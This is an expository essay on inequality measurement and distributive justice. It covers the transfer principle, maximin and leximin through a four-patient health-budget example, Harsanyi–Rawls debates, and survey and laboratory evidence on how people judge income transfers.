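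When α is positive, even the weak form can fail. Hippeläinen compares a society with the Lorenz curve x³, where incomes rise smoothly from zero to three times the mean, with a two-class society, where most people in the lower half have about half the mean and most in the upper half have about one and a half times the mean. The two-class society Lorenz-dominates the smooth one, so every index that satisfies the transfer principle ranks it as no more unequal. But its Lorenz curve bends sharply in the middle, with a maximum curvature of about 6.1, compared with 1.8 for the smooth society, and an index with enough aversion to stratification ranks it as worse.

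Changing incomes from (1, 3, 7, 9) to (2, 2, 8, 8) illustrates the disagreement. The change takes two Pigou–Dalton transfers, one among the poor and one among the rich, and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.30. It also replaces four different incomes with two uniform groups. A planner who worries about social division may regard that as a loss, and for this reason the literature on polarization has long kept polarization measures separate from inequality indices. Hippeläinen takes the same view and treats the index with positive α as a combined measure of inequality and stratification.

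## Maximin when one patient is very costly to treat

Inequality indices mostly compare ways of dividing a fixed total. In health care the total depends on who gets treated, because the same money may buy one patient ten times as much health as another. A planner can therefore seldom transfer health one-for-one between two patients. The planner must decide how much health some patients should give up so that a worse-off patient can gain one unit, and maximin puts no limit on that amount.

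### A budget of 100 and four patients

Suppose four patients start at a health level of 0 and share a budget of 100. Three of them gain 1 unit of health for each unit of money, and the fourth gains 0.1. Maximin brings everyone to the same level h, because money spent lifting anyone above the minimum could be used to raise the minimum instead. Reaching h costs h for each of the first three patients and 10h for the fourth, so 13h = 100 and h is about 7.7. About 77 of the 100 units of money go to the fourth patient. The four patients gain about 31 units of health in total, whereas spending everything on the first three would have produced 100.

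Maximin spends more on a treatment the less effective it is. If the fourth patient gains only 0.01 per unit of money, that patient receives 97 units and everyone ends up at 0.97. At 0.001, the patient receives 99.7 units and everyone ends up at 0.1. But if the treatment has no effect, the lowest level is 0 whatever the planner does, so maximin ranks all allocations equally, and leximin gives the other three patients 33.3 units each. Whether those three get nearly all of the money or almost none can therefore depend on a medical opinion about whether the treatment has a tiny effect or none.

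Money can often improve a patient's health only up to a limit. Suppose the fourth patient can benefit from at most 20, which buys 2 units of health, so the minimum cannot exceed 2. The planner can bring the other three up to 2 units each for a further 6 and leave 74 unspent, and maximin ranks this as highly as any other allocation. Leximin also spends 20 on the fourth patient but divides the remaining 80 equally among the other three, who reach 26.7 each. Software that only maximises the minimum may return either allocation.

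Without the cap, Atkinson's family of welfare functions lies between the sum and maximin. The sum is the same however the first three patients divide the money, so the table shows an equal split.

| Objective | Health of each of the first three | Health of the fourth | Money spent on the fourth | Total health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ε = 0.5 | 32.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 97 |
| ε = 1 | 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 78 |
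| ε = 2 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 51 | 54 |
| ε = 10 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 73 | 35 |
| Maximin | 7.7 | 7.7 | 77 | 31 |

At ε = 1, everyone receives the same amount of money. The costly patient receives less than the others when ε is below 1 and more when it is above 1. A planner who thinks a costly illness justifies spending more on a patient, within limits, would choose a value above 1 but well short of maximin.

### Harsanyi's cases

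Harsanyi used cases of this kind against Rawls. In one, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one, with a tiny risk of dying in a crash. Under the maximin rule, this person should stay in New York however small the risk is, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street. This is a strong objection to maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, but Rawls kept his principle separate from that rule. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, conceded that Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow had "not unreasonably" thought that his case rested on a great aversion to uncertainty, and added that this would be a very weak argument.

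Harsanyi's other cases are about distribution itself. In the best known, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, but Patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi holds that the difference principle requires treating B, the less fortunate of the two, while utilitarianism and common sense favor treating A.

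The formal rule does not clearly give that result. If utility is the number of years a patient has left, treating A might give A and B (40, 0), and treating B might give them (0, 0.5). The minimum is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the two choices equally, and leximin favors treating A because 40 is more than 0.5. Harsanyi's result follows only if B counts as worse off than A even when A dies of pneumonia, perhaps because of what B has already suffered. Anyone who applies maximin to patients has to decide whether to compare their whole lives, their remaining years or their condition before treatment.

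A second case avoids this difficulty. Society can spend leftover resources on teaching higher mathematics to A, who has exceptional ability and longs to study it, or on remedial training for B, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie shoelaces. Suppose the first option gives A and B utilities of (90, 10) and the second gives (50, 11). B is the worse-off person either way, so maximin selects the training, which leaves A with 40 fewer units and B with 1 more. Harsanyi extends the case to a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve one person's condition. Society could afford it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. The difference principle would require the treatment no matter how many people lost their education.

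Harsanyi says Rawls accepted such results because he thought that giving priority to whoever benefits most would treat the others merely as means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi replies that B has no prior right to the resources, so refusing them to B does not use B for anyone's ends. He adds that if refusing B a trivial benefit counted as using B, refusing A an important one would be worse. This reply seems right, at least in that Kant's formula cannot show whether A or B has the stronger claim.

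### Rawls's replies

Rawls had already considered a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice*, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-placed another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices do not arise in a society that also protects equal liberties and fair opportunity, and that social justice does not consist of handing out arbitrary amounts to given individuals. In such a society, he argued, the better-off earn more because their work requires training or responsibility, and the gap tends to close as more people acquire the training.

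*Justice as Fairness* restates this with a curve that plots the prospects of the less advantaged against those of the more advantaged. The objection depends on a long, nearly flat stretch of the curve, where one group's prospects change greatly and the other's hardly at all. Rawls thinks such stretches are very unlikely. Where the curve rises, competition among well-trained people keeps high earnings down. Where it falls, he again expects a way to pass part of the gains to the less advantaged, such as taxation. He insists that a proper counterexample must satisfy all the assumptions behind the principle.

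This reply is reasonable for wages. It helps little with the costly patient, because competition cannot change a patient's biological response to treatment and taxes cannot move health from one person to another. The choice between 33.3 for three people and 7.7 for four is the kind of case Rawls did not expect to arise, in which the better off lose much more than the worst off gains. He can avoid the example only by saying that the principle does not apply to it.

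In a 1974 passage that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls wrote that the criterion does not cover how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students, and that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He argued that the two patients could just as well be several hundred thousand patients competing for a nation's doctors and hospital beds, and that it would be strange if moral principles changed once a case involved more than some number x of people.

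Harsanyi's paper also discusses a large-scale case, saving for future generations. Technical progress will probably make later generations richer, so saving transfers resources from poorer people to richer ones, and the difference principle would require zero net saving. Rawls saw the problem and dealt with saving separately by assuming that the people in the original position care about their descendants, an assumption Harsanyi considered ad hoc.

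Harsanyi's reply is decisive if the distinction is about numbers, but by 2001 Rawls drew it between kinds of institution. The basic structure shapes people's aims and opportunities from birth, and he argued that principles suited to it may not suit the associations within it. He called the principles for firms, churches, universities and families "local justice". The basic structure limits what these associations may do, so a church may expel heretics but not burn them. The difference principle does not, however, tell parents how to divide the family's wealth among their children. A hospital dividing its budget seems to belong with these cases. A national health service is harder to place, because it is large and people depend on it throughout their lives.

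Rawls's approach to national health care differs from applying maximin to individual patients. He argues that legislators who know how common and how costly various illnesses are should provide care for the least advantaged group up to the point where more would lower that group's overall expectations. The same resources must also fund education, investment, pensions and defence. He considers treatment urgent when it returns people to normal working and civic life, and he generally doesn't count cosmetic medicine as a need. Expectations cover a whole life, so two people can start with equal expectations and later receive very different amounts of care.

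If each of the four patients had been equally likely to become the costly one, any rule that ignores names would have given them all the same expected health. This would be 7.7 units under maximin and 25 if the costly patient gets nothing. Comparing expected health thus gives no reason to spend 77 on the fourth patient. Rawls does not infer that the fourth should get nothing, because he defines expectations in terms of primary goods and the urgency of a treatment also counts. He leaves the balance to legislators.

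His measure of advantage also matters. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, identifies an equal division of income and wealth as the starting point of Rawls's reciprocity argument. Applying maximin to the money in the example gives each patient 25, which leaves the fourth with 2.5 units of health. Applying maximin to health instead cuts the money for each of the other three from 25 to 7.7. The extreme result therefore comes from measuring advantage by health rather than by resources. Amartya Sen objected to measuring by resources, arguing against Rawls that equal resources do not give equal abilities to people whose bodies differ, for example in whether they can move about unaided.

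A "Rawlsian" rule can maximise either the lowest amount of money or the lowest level of health, and here that choice decides whether the fourth patient receives 25 or 77. Even Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in some problems, such as setting income tax. If a study based on maximin recommends a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is probably a little lower. The approximation is useful only when maximin and utilitarianism give similar answers, which they do not for the four patients.

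### Hammond's condition and the route to leximin

A planner can instead use axioms to argue for maximin for patients. Hammond Equity, which Peter Hammond introduced in 1976, drops the transfer principle's requirement that the gain equal the loss. Dubey and Laguzzi describe its strict form, Strong Equity, as letting the worse-off person choose between the two allocations for society.

Its consequences become clear when a planner applies it repeatedly to the four patients, starting from (33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0), the best leximin allocation among those that spend nothing on the fourth patient.

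1. Lower the first patient to 7 and raise the fourth to 1. The fourth is worse off than the first both before and after, so (7, 33.3, 33.3, 1) is at least as good as the starting point.
2. Do the same with the second patient, which gives (7, 7, 33.3, 2).
3. Do the same with the third, which gives (7, 7, 7, 3).
4. The maximin allocation, (7.7, 7.7, 7.7, 7.7), is better than this for everyone, so by weak Pareto it is strictly better.

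If the ranking is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the maximin allocation must be strictly better than the starting point. The size of anyone's loss did not matter at any step. The same method works for any two allocations whose lowest levels differ.

When the lowest levels are equal, the planner compares the two allocations at the first rank where they differ. Hammond's condition makes (2, 6, 8) at least as good as (2, 5, 111), and strong Pareto makes (2, 7, 9) better than (2, 6, 8), so (2, 7, 9) is better than (2, 5, 111). The second comparison needs strong Pareto because the person at 2 gains nothing. Anonymity lets the planner compare people by rank rather than by name. A complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond's condition must therefore be leximin.

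Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, traces this kind of derivation to Hammond and to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977). D'Aspremont and Gevers also gave a different derivation, based on what a planner can know. If planners can compare people's levels but not the sizes of their gains and losses, a ranking cannot depend on how large a loss is relative to a gain. Combined with standard axioms, this restriction leads to a "rank dictatorship", in which one position in the order, such as the lowest, decides the ranking. If the ranking must also show concern for the worse-off, that position is the lowest. This result resembles the earlier theorem in which the transfer principle and a rescaling condition produce leximin. The assumption that planners cannot compare the sizes of gains is hard to accept for health budgets, because a planner who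 knows that money does ten times as much for one patient as for another is already making that comparison.

In the table, a person at 2 gains 0.01 and a better-off person at 10 loses some amount. For each standard, the second column gives the largest loss that does not make the allocation worse.

| Standard | Largest tolerable loss |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.01 |
| Sum of square roots (ε = 0.5) | 0.022 |
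| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.050 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.24 |
| Atkinson, ε = 10 | 7.2 |
| Hammond Equity | any loss below 7.99 |
| Leximin | any loss below 8 |

The transfer principle alone justifies only a loss of exactly 0.01. Monotonicity extends this to smaller losses, but the two conditions together don't determine whether larger losses are acceptable. Someone can therefore accept the transfer principle and reject every table entry greater than 0.01.

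Although Hammond's condition always narrows the gap between the two people it compares, leximin can favour a less equal distribution. With the cap of 20, the planner could give all four patients 2 units of health or give three of them 26.7 and the fourth 2. Leximin ranks the second option higher because three people gain and nobody loses, even though the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.23. An egalitarian who objects to gaps as such must find something bad in that change, even if it is better overall. Rawls calls the difference principle egalitarian in the narrower sense that it selects the efficient point on his curve closest to equality. Leximin can equally express a prioritarian view taken to its limit.

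### Many small gains against one large loss

Hammond's condition compares two people at a time, but the hardest cases set one person's large interest against the small interests of many. Sakamoto quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should not wait for the end of the match, however many people are watching. A planner who adds up utilities would wait if the audience were large enough, because the viewers' total annoyance would outweigh Jones's pain. Maximin requires stopping the broadcast if Jones is the worst-off, but it would also require this to spare him the mildest discomfort.

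Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, look for a position in between, which gives the worse-off some priority but not absolute priority. A theorem by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), makes this difficult. It shows that a planner must accept maximin if they accept two principles. The first is that tiny gains to any number of well-off people never justify a much larger loss to the worst-off. The second is replication invariance, which means that the ranking of two distributions stays the same if every person in both becomes k identical people.

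The second assumption, replication invariance, seems plausible because a policy that is right for one clinic ought to be right for ten identical clinics. A proof by Sakamoto shows how strong this assumption is when combined with the transfer principle. Suppose that a gain of 10 to one badly off person outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of well-off people. Suppose also that there are 1,000 copies each of one badly off person and one well-off person. The rule allows us to give 10 to one badly off copy and take 1 from every well-off copy. Pigou–Dalton transfers can then share the 10 equally among the badly off copies, so that each gains 0.01. By replication invariance, the same judgment applies to the original two people, so a gain of 0.01 to the badly off person outweighs a loss of 1 to the well-off person. With a million copies, a gain of 0.00001 would outweigh the same loss.

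Most people would also want some aggregation, so that a small loss to one person does not block large gains to many. Sakamoto proves that, if a fixed number of gainers is always enough to outweigh such a loss, aggregation conflicts with protecting the badly off, even without replication invariance. Suppose, in addition to the earlier rule, that a gain of 5 to each of ten people outweighs a loss of 2 to one person. Six people are badly off, at 20, and 360 are well off, at 100.

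Applying the first rule once for each badly off person raises the six to 30 and lowers everyone else to 94. The second rule then allows taking 2 from one of the six to give 5 to each of ten well-off people. Repeating this 36 times, so that each of the six loses 2 six times and each well-off person gains 5 once, leaves the six at 18 and the others at 99. Each step counted as acceptable, but everybody is worse off than at the start, so no transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto can accept both rules.

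One response is to give up transitivity, as Scanlon, Alex Voorhoeve, and Fleurbaey and colleagues have proposed. The planner then accepts the verdict at each step but denies that these verdicts together determine how the first option compares with the last. However, the comparisons may form a cycle, leaving no best option to choose.

The costly patient's case does not fit Scanlon's pattern. Under leximin, lifting the cap on spending raises that patient from 2 to 7.7, a gain of 5.7, and lowers each of the other three from 26.7 to 7.7, a loss of 19. Each loser has more at stake than the gainer, so a planner who refuses to add up trivial benefits can also refuse to spend 77 on the costly patient, by rejecting absolute priority for the worst off.

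### Rankings that limit both tyrannies

Fleurbaey and Tungodden kept transitivity and dropped replication invariance. Their example is the geometric Gini ordering, which ranks people from worst-off to best-off and divides the weight by a constant factor at each successive rank. If that factor is 1.01, the weights never add up to more than 101 times the worst-off person's weight, however large the population, so a small loss to each of many people cannot add up without limit.

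Sakamoto objects that large gains cannot add up either. When the ordering applies these weights to the square roots of utilities, it ranks a million people with a utility of 100 each above a population in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and 999,000 have 300. A loss of 10 to one person outweighs a gain of 200 to each of 999,000 others, which is close to the behaviour that made maximin objectionable.

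Sakamoto's alternative, in a version of the paper revised in January 2025, combines a poverty measure with an average. For n people and a threshold θ, it is

V(u) = λ × Σ (uᵢ − θ) for everyone below θ + (1 − λ) × (1/n) Σ uᵢ for everyone.

The first part adds up how far people fall short of the threshold and does not shrink as the population grows, while the second part divides by n. With λ = 0.2 and a very large population, a gain of 10 to one person who stays below the threshold adds 2 to the first part, while a loss of 1 to everybody else lowers the second by only about 0.8. The overall score therefore rises however many other people there are. A loss of 1 to someone below the threshold lowers the first part by 0.2, and a gain of 10 for at least 2.5% of the population makes up for it. Both protections therefore hold, provided that aggregation requires a large enough share of the population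 rather than a fixed number of people.

The formula satisfies the weak form of the transfer principle but not the strict one, because transfers between two people above the threshold leave it unchanged. It is also not replication invariant, and a planner may find the results hard to defend. A gain of 10 to each of 1,000 people can justify the loss of 1 in a town of 10,000 but not in a city of a million, even though the additional 990,000 residents neither gain nor lose.

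The same effect occurs with the costly patient. With four patients, a threshold of 5 and λ = 0.2, the costly patient receives nothing under the formula, because a unit of money adds 0.2 to V when spent on an ordinary patient above the threshold and 0.04 when spent on the costly one. If 36 more ordinary patients are added and the budget rises to 1,000, which keeps it at 25 per head, the two figures become 0.02 and 0.022. The costly patient then receives 50, enough to reach the threshold. Sakamoto allows λ to change with population size, which could offset this, but the planner then has to justify a value for every size.

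Sakamoto acknowledges a further problem and illustrates it with an example named Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With a threshold of 0 and λ = 0.2, lowering one person from 0 to −100 counts as an improvement under the formula if everyone else rises from 100 to 200, because V increases from 80 to 140. A ceiling on how much each person's well-being can add to the average would prevent this, but as Sakamoto notes, gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing. Threshold formulas for health budgets address the opposite worry by limiting how much the better-off must give up.

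## Whether people accept the transfer principle and maximin

Philosophers and economists have mostly defended or attacked the two tests with arguments and invented cases. Other researchers have asked students, members of the public and small groups in laboratories what they think, and many of the answers conflict with both tests. Someone might understand the transfer principle and still reject it.

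### One unit moved in four ways

*Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition* (Chateauneuf and Moyes, 2005) starts with four people whose incomes are (1, 3, 5, 7). If the richest person gives one unit to the second richest, the incomes become (1, 3, 6, 6). This closes the gap between those two people, but it increases the second richest person's lead over the poorest from 4 to 5 and over the second poorest from 2 to 3.

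The table compares this with three other transfers of one unit. It numbers people from the poorest (1st) to the richest (4th).

| Transfer | Result | Gaps that widen | Gaps that narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th to 3rd | (1, 3, 6, 6) | 1st–3rd, 2nd–3rd | 1st–4th, 2nd–4th, 3rd–4th |
| 3rd to 2nd | (1, 4, 4, 7) | 1st–2nd, 3rd–4th | 1st–3rd, 2nd–3rd, 2nd–4th |
| 2nd to 1st | (2, 2, 5, 7) | 2nd–3rd, 2nd–4th | 1st–2nd, 1st–3rd, 1st–4th |
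| 4th to 1st | (2, 3, 5, 6) | none | all except 2nd–3rd, which stays the same |

A transfer always widens the gap between the receiver and anyone poorer, and between the giver and anyone richer. Only a transfer from the richest person to the poorest avoids both effects. The sum of the six gaps still falls after every transfer, from 20 to 18 in the first three cases and to 14 in the last, and the Gini coefficient falls with it because it depends on this sum. Someone who thinks that inequality falls only when no gap widens will accept only the last transfer as a reduction in inequality.

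### Answers from students

Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell were the first to test the transfer principle with a questionnaire, reported in *Measurement of Income Inequality* (1992). They surveyed 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany who had some training in economics but had not studied inequality measurement. One question compared (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), in which the third person has given one unit to the second. Only 35% of the students thought the second distribution was less unequal, while 42% thought it was more unequal and 22% saw no difference.

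A later question described a transfer in words. In it, one person gives income to someone who has less, still has more afterwards, and nobody else's income changes. This time 60% agreed that inequality had fallen. Another 24% chose the answer that other people's relative positions had also changed, so nobody could say in advance what had happened to inequality.

Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated the questionnaire with about 130 students in Warsaw and got similar results, with 38% agreeing on the numerical question and 55% on the verbal one. The two answers were almost independent, since 23% of the students agreed both times and about 21% would have done so if the answers were unrelated.

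Jancewicz then interviewed some of the students whose answers were puzzling. Those who rejected the numerical transfer often pointed out that the incomes in the first list are evenly spaced, while those in the second are not and leave the poorest person further from the others. Most had not noticed that a transfer turned one list into the other. When they read the verbal question, they thought of obvious cases, such as a rich person giving to a poor one. One interviewee said that moving money to poorer people seems fair, "except in the case here".

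Students who saw no difference in inequality violate the strict form of the transfer principle but not the weak form. Only the 42% who thought inequality had risen violate both.

Later surveys tested a wider range of transfers. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) brings together five of these surveys, of 134 to 653 students each. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of students who judged the distribution more unequal before the transfer, as the strict transfer principle requires.

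| Before | After | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (3, 5, 9, 20, 29) | 54% | 80% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 30) | (10, 10, 10, 20, 20) | 54% | 77% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 6, 9, 20, 29) | 47% | 71% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 10, 9, 15, 30) | 45% | 61% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 6, 9, 19, 30) | 40% | 58% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 6, 8, 20, 30) | 33% | 58% |

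Between 10% and 26% of students agreed with the transfer principle on every question. Support was highest when the richest person gave to the poorest and lowest when both people were in the middle, which is consistent with the argument about gaps.

But that argument cannot explain all the disagreement. The lowest figure in each of the first four rows comes from *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* (Amiel, Cowell and Slottje, 2004), a survey of economics students at 17 American universities. Only 54% of the students thought that a transfer from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality, although such a transfer widens no gap. The rest were either confused or judging inequality by something other than gaps.

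### A survey of the French public

Students are an unusual group, so Aymeric and Magdalou surveyed 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. In January 2021 each respondent compared 44 pairs of income distributions for five people who were otherwise identical. For each pair, the respondent chose the less unequal distribution or said the two were equally unequal. In 40 pairs, the second distribution was made by moving one unit of income between two people in the first, which was a list such as (2, 6, 10, 14, 18). The other four pairs were checks, in which the second distribution gave everybody 10.

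Only 448 respondents (44%) passed the checks by choosing the perfectly equal list all four times, and 20% never chose it. The table covers those 448.

| Who takes part in the transfer | Less unequal afterwards | No difference | More unequal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest gives to the poorest | 66.8% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| The poorest receives, but the richest does not give | 59.3% | 28.7% | 12.0% |
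| The richest gives, but the poorest does not receive | 52.0% | 34.0% | 14.1% |
| Neither takes part | 39.4% | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The 2024 paper counts up to 60% of respondents as rejecting standard transfers, including those who saw no difference. In the last row, fewer than one answer in five conflicts with the weak form of the principle. The survey is therefore strong evidence against general acceptance of the strict form, but much weaker evidence against the weak form. In the version in the *Journal of Economic Inequality*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2025) lower the figure to 50% but still find more support for the other kinds of transfer.

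Respondents generally cared more about who received the money than about who gave it, but this varied with their politics. On the far left, 65% accepted transfers to the poorest from someone other than the richest, and 48% accepted transfers from the richest to someone other than the poorest. On the far right, the figures were 56% and 55%.

The differences shrank when the survey described the transfers in words. Among people who found these questions clear, acceptance ranged from 57% for a transfer with no restrictions to 69% for one in which whole groups give and receive. As in Warsaw, people seem to find a principle more attractive when it is described in words than when it is presented through an awkward numerical case.

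### Orderings that count fewer transfers

Chateauneuf and Moyes replace the usual Lorenz dominance ranking with three stricter orderings of distributions that have the same total and the same number of people.

- All gaps: one distribution is at least as equal as another if no gap between any two ranks is larger.
- Deprivation: add up the gaps between each person and everyone richer. This sum must not rise for anyone.
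- Satisfaction: add up the gaps between each person and everyone poorer. Again, the sum must not rise for anyone.

The idea of deprivation comes from the sociologist W. G. Runciman, who argued in 1966 that people judge their situation by comparing themselves with others they see as better treated. Satisfaction, its counterpart, is the comfort of being ahead of others. A distribution with less satisfaction counts as more equal, because satisfaction disappears when all incomes are the same.

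For the distribution (1, 3, 5, 7), the deprivation sums from poorest to richest are 12, 6, 2 and 0. After the fourth person gives one unit to the third, they are 12, 6, 0 and 0. The two poorest people's sums stay the same because each is now one unit further from the third person but one unit closer to the fourth. The deprivation ordering therefore counts this transfer as an improvement, although it widens two gaps. The satisfaction sums change from 0, 2, 6 and 12 to 0, 2, 8 and 8. The third person's sum rises because that person is now further ahead of the two poorest, while the fourth person's sum falls, so the satisfaction ordering leaves the two distributions unranked.

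A transfer from the second poorest person to the poorest is an improvement under the satisfaction ordering but not under the deprivation ordering, because the satisfaction sums fall or stay the same while the giver's deprivation rises from 6 to 8. The transfer between the two people in the middle is not an improvement under either ordering. If one person is strictly poorest and one strictly richest, a single transfer improves a distribution under the deprivation ordering only if the richest gives, and under the satisfaction ordering only if the poorest receives. Under the all-gaps ordering, it improves the distribution only if the richest gives and the poorest receives.

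Larger changes have to involve groups. Under the deprivation ordering, if someone gives, everyone richer must give the same amount, but one person may receive it all. Under the satisfaction ordering, one person may give it all, but if someone receives, everyone poorer must receive the same amount. The all-gaps ordering imposes both requirements. For each ordering, repeated transfers of the type it requires can produce every improvement.

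None of the three orderings reverses a ranking by Lorenz dominance, but each leaves more pairs unranked. A person who adopts the all-gaps ordering can therefore leave (1, 3, 6, 6) and (1, 3, 5, 7) unranked instead of calling the first more unequal.

### The Chateauneuf–Moyes condition

Chen and Hooker turn the all-gaps idea into a test for social welfare functions, which they call the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition. List the utilities from lowest to highest, u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and choose two ranks h < k. Everyone from rank 1 to rank h gains δ, and everyone from rank k to rank n loses ε, with

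h × δ = (n − k + 1) × ε.

This keeps the total fixed. The order of the people must not change, and anyone between the two groups keeps the same utility. The condition requires W(after) ≥ W(before) for every such change. For example, with h = 2 and k = 4, the richest person in (1, 3, 5, 7) loses 1 and the two poorest gain 0.5 each, giving (1.5, 3.5, 5, 6).

A group transfer of this kind is made up of ordinary Pigou–Dalton transfers, so every formula that passes the weak transfer principle also passes the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition. The McLoone index and some threshold formulas for health budgets pass the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition but fail the weak transfer principle.

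The difference disappears for formulas that add up a score g for each person. Suppose such a formula passes the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition. Moving one unit from the richest to the poorest in (5, 6, 6, 7) gives (6, 6, 6, 6), so the total score must not fall:

2g(6) ≥ g(5) + g(7).

Moving one unit from the third person to the second in (1, 5, 7, 20) gives (1, 6, 6, 20). The second person is now further from the poorest and the third is further from the richest, but the scores of the poorest and richest do not change. The total changes by 2g(6) − g(5) − g(7), as before, so it cannot fall here either. The same argument works for any two utility levels, so g must be concave. Chateauneuf and Moyes prove that all three cautious orderings and Lorenz dominance lead to this requirement. A planner who adds up individual scores therefore cannot accept transfers from richest to poorest while rejecting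 transfers in the middle.

A formula that weights people by rank can separate the two. Let W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with utilities in increasing order. Moving one unit from rank k to a lower rank h, without changing the order, changes W by wₕ − wₖ. The requirements on the weights are then:

- Weak transfer principle: no weight is larger than the weight of anyone poorer.
- Deprivation: each weight is at least the average of the weights of everyone richer.
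- Satisfaction: each weight is at most the average of the weights of everyone poorer.
- Chateauneuf–Moyes: wherever one divides the list in two, the poorer part has at least as high an average weight as the richer part.

The next table applies four sets of weights to the transfers from (1, 3, 5, 7). The first set is the one used in the Gini coefficient.

| Weights, poorest to richest | Requirements met | 4th to 3rd | 3rd to 2nd | 2nd to 1st | 4th to 1st |
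|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3, 1 | all four | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | all except the transfer principle | +2 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | deprivation and Chateauneuf–Moyes | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | satisfaction and Chateauneuf–Moyes | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |

All the weights are positive, so all four formulas satisfy monotonicity. But the last three are hard to defend except as descriptions of opinions. With weights of 4, 2, 3 and 1, a gain to the third person counts for more than an equal gain to the poorer second person. A planner would need a reason for this, such as concern about people in the middle falling behind the top.

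Aymeric and Magdalou used the French answers to estimate such weights for each of the 448 respondents. When they let each weight vary freely, about 76% of respondents had weights that satisfied the all-gaps requirement. Only 10% to 36%, depending on the estimation method, had weights that satisfied the transfer principle. Yet the median respondent's weights were close to those of the Gini coefficient.

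They also tried a simpler model with one parameter, η, for how steeply the weights fall with rank. All weights are equal at η = 1, and η = 2 gives the Gini coefficient. The median estimate was 2.04 or 2.23, and at least 81% of respondents had a value above 1. This is weaker support for the transfer principle than it appears, because the model cannot be used to test the four requirements separately. The weights satisfy all of them if η is at least 1 and none if it is lower. Individual estimates varied widely, with a quarter of respondents below about 1.4 and another quarter above 5, so the Gini coefficient matches the median French respondent much better than it matches most others.

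### Groups that choose a principle

Experiments on maximin have usually asked people to choose a general rule. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tried to recreate Rawls's original position. Participants had to agree on a principle for distributing income without knowing where they would fall in the distribution. The main candidates were maximin (Rawls's difference principle), the highest average income, and the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum for everyone. The researchers tested two predictions drawn from Rawls's theory, that groups would agree unanimously and that they would choose maximin.

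The groups reached agreement, but they overwhelmingly chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. The rules lead to different choices among three income distributions.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12, 14) | 10 | 12 | maximin |
| (8, 20, 35) | 8 | 21 | average with a floor of 5 |
| (3, 25, 50) | 3 | 26 | highest average |

People who choose the second distribution care about the worst-off, since they give up 5 units of average income to keep everyone above the floor. But they will not give up another 9 to raise the lowest income from 8 to 10. Their choice depends on where the floor is set, and a floor of 9 would lead to the same distribution as maximin. Agreeing on the rule therefore leaves the choice largely open until the group also agrees on the floor.

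The floor rule also passes the weak transfer principle. A Pigou–Dalton transfer leaves the average unchanged and never lowers the minimum, so an allocation that meets the floor still meets it afterward. Transfers between people already above the floor make no difference. The rule that the laboratory groups chose is therefore compatible with the weak principle, which most survey answers also respect.

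Polish researchers repeated the early experiments, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer used the Polish data in an international comparison in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Later veil-of-ignorance experiments with other designs also gave maximin little support. The difference principle described the behaviour of only 13.7% of subjects in an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) and 9% in one by Traub and colleagues (2005).

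These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil will choose maximin, but they are weaker evidence on whether the difference principle is just. People who do not know their future place have a personal reason to compare risks, so their choice partly reflects how much risk they will accept. The groups chose a principle close to the alternative that Rawls later conceded cautious people might accept. An experiment about unknown future places also does not test his argument from reciprocity.

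Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a laboratory agreement is more than a survey of existing beliefs, because a group can bring together more perspectives than one person and the veil of ignorance weakens the influence of self-interest. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowledge of their own interests, but they reached opposite conclusions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer blame this on each philosopher reasoning alone, with one person's experience and values.

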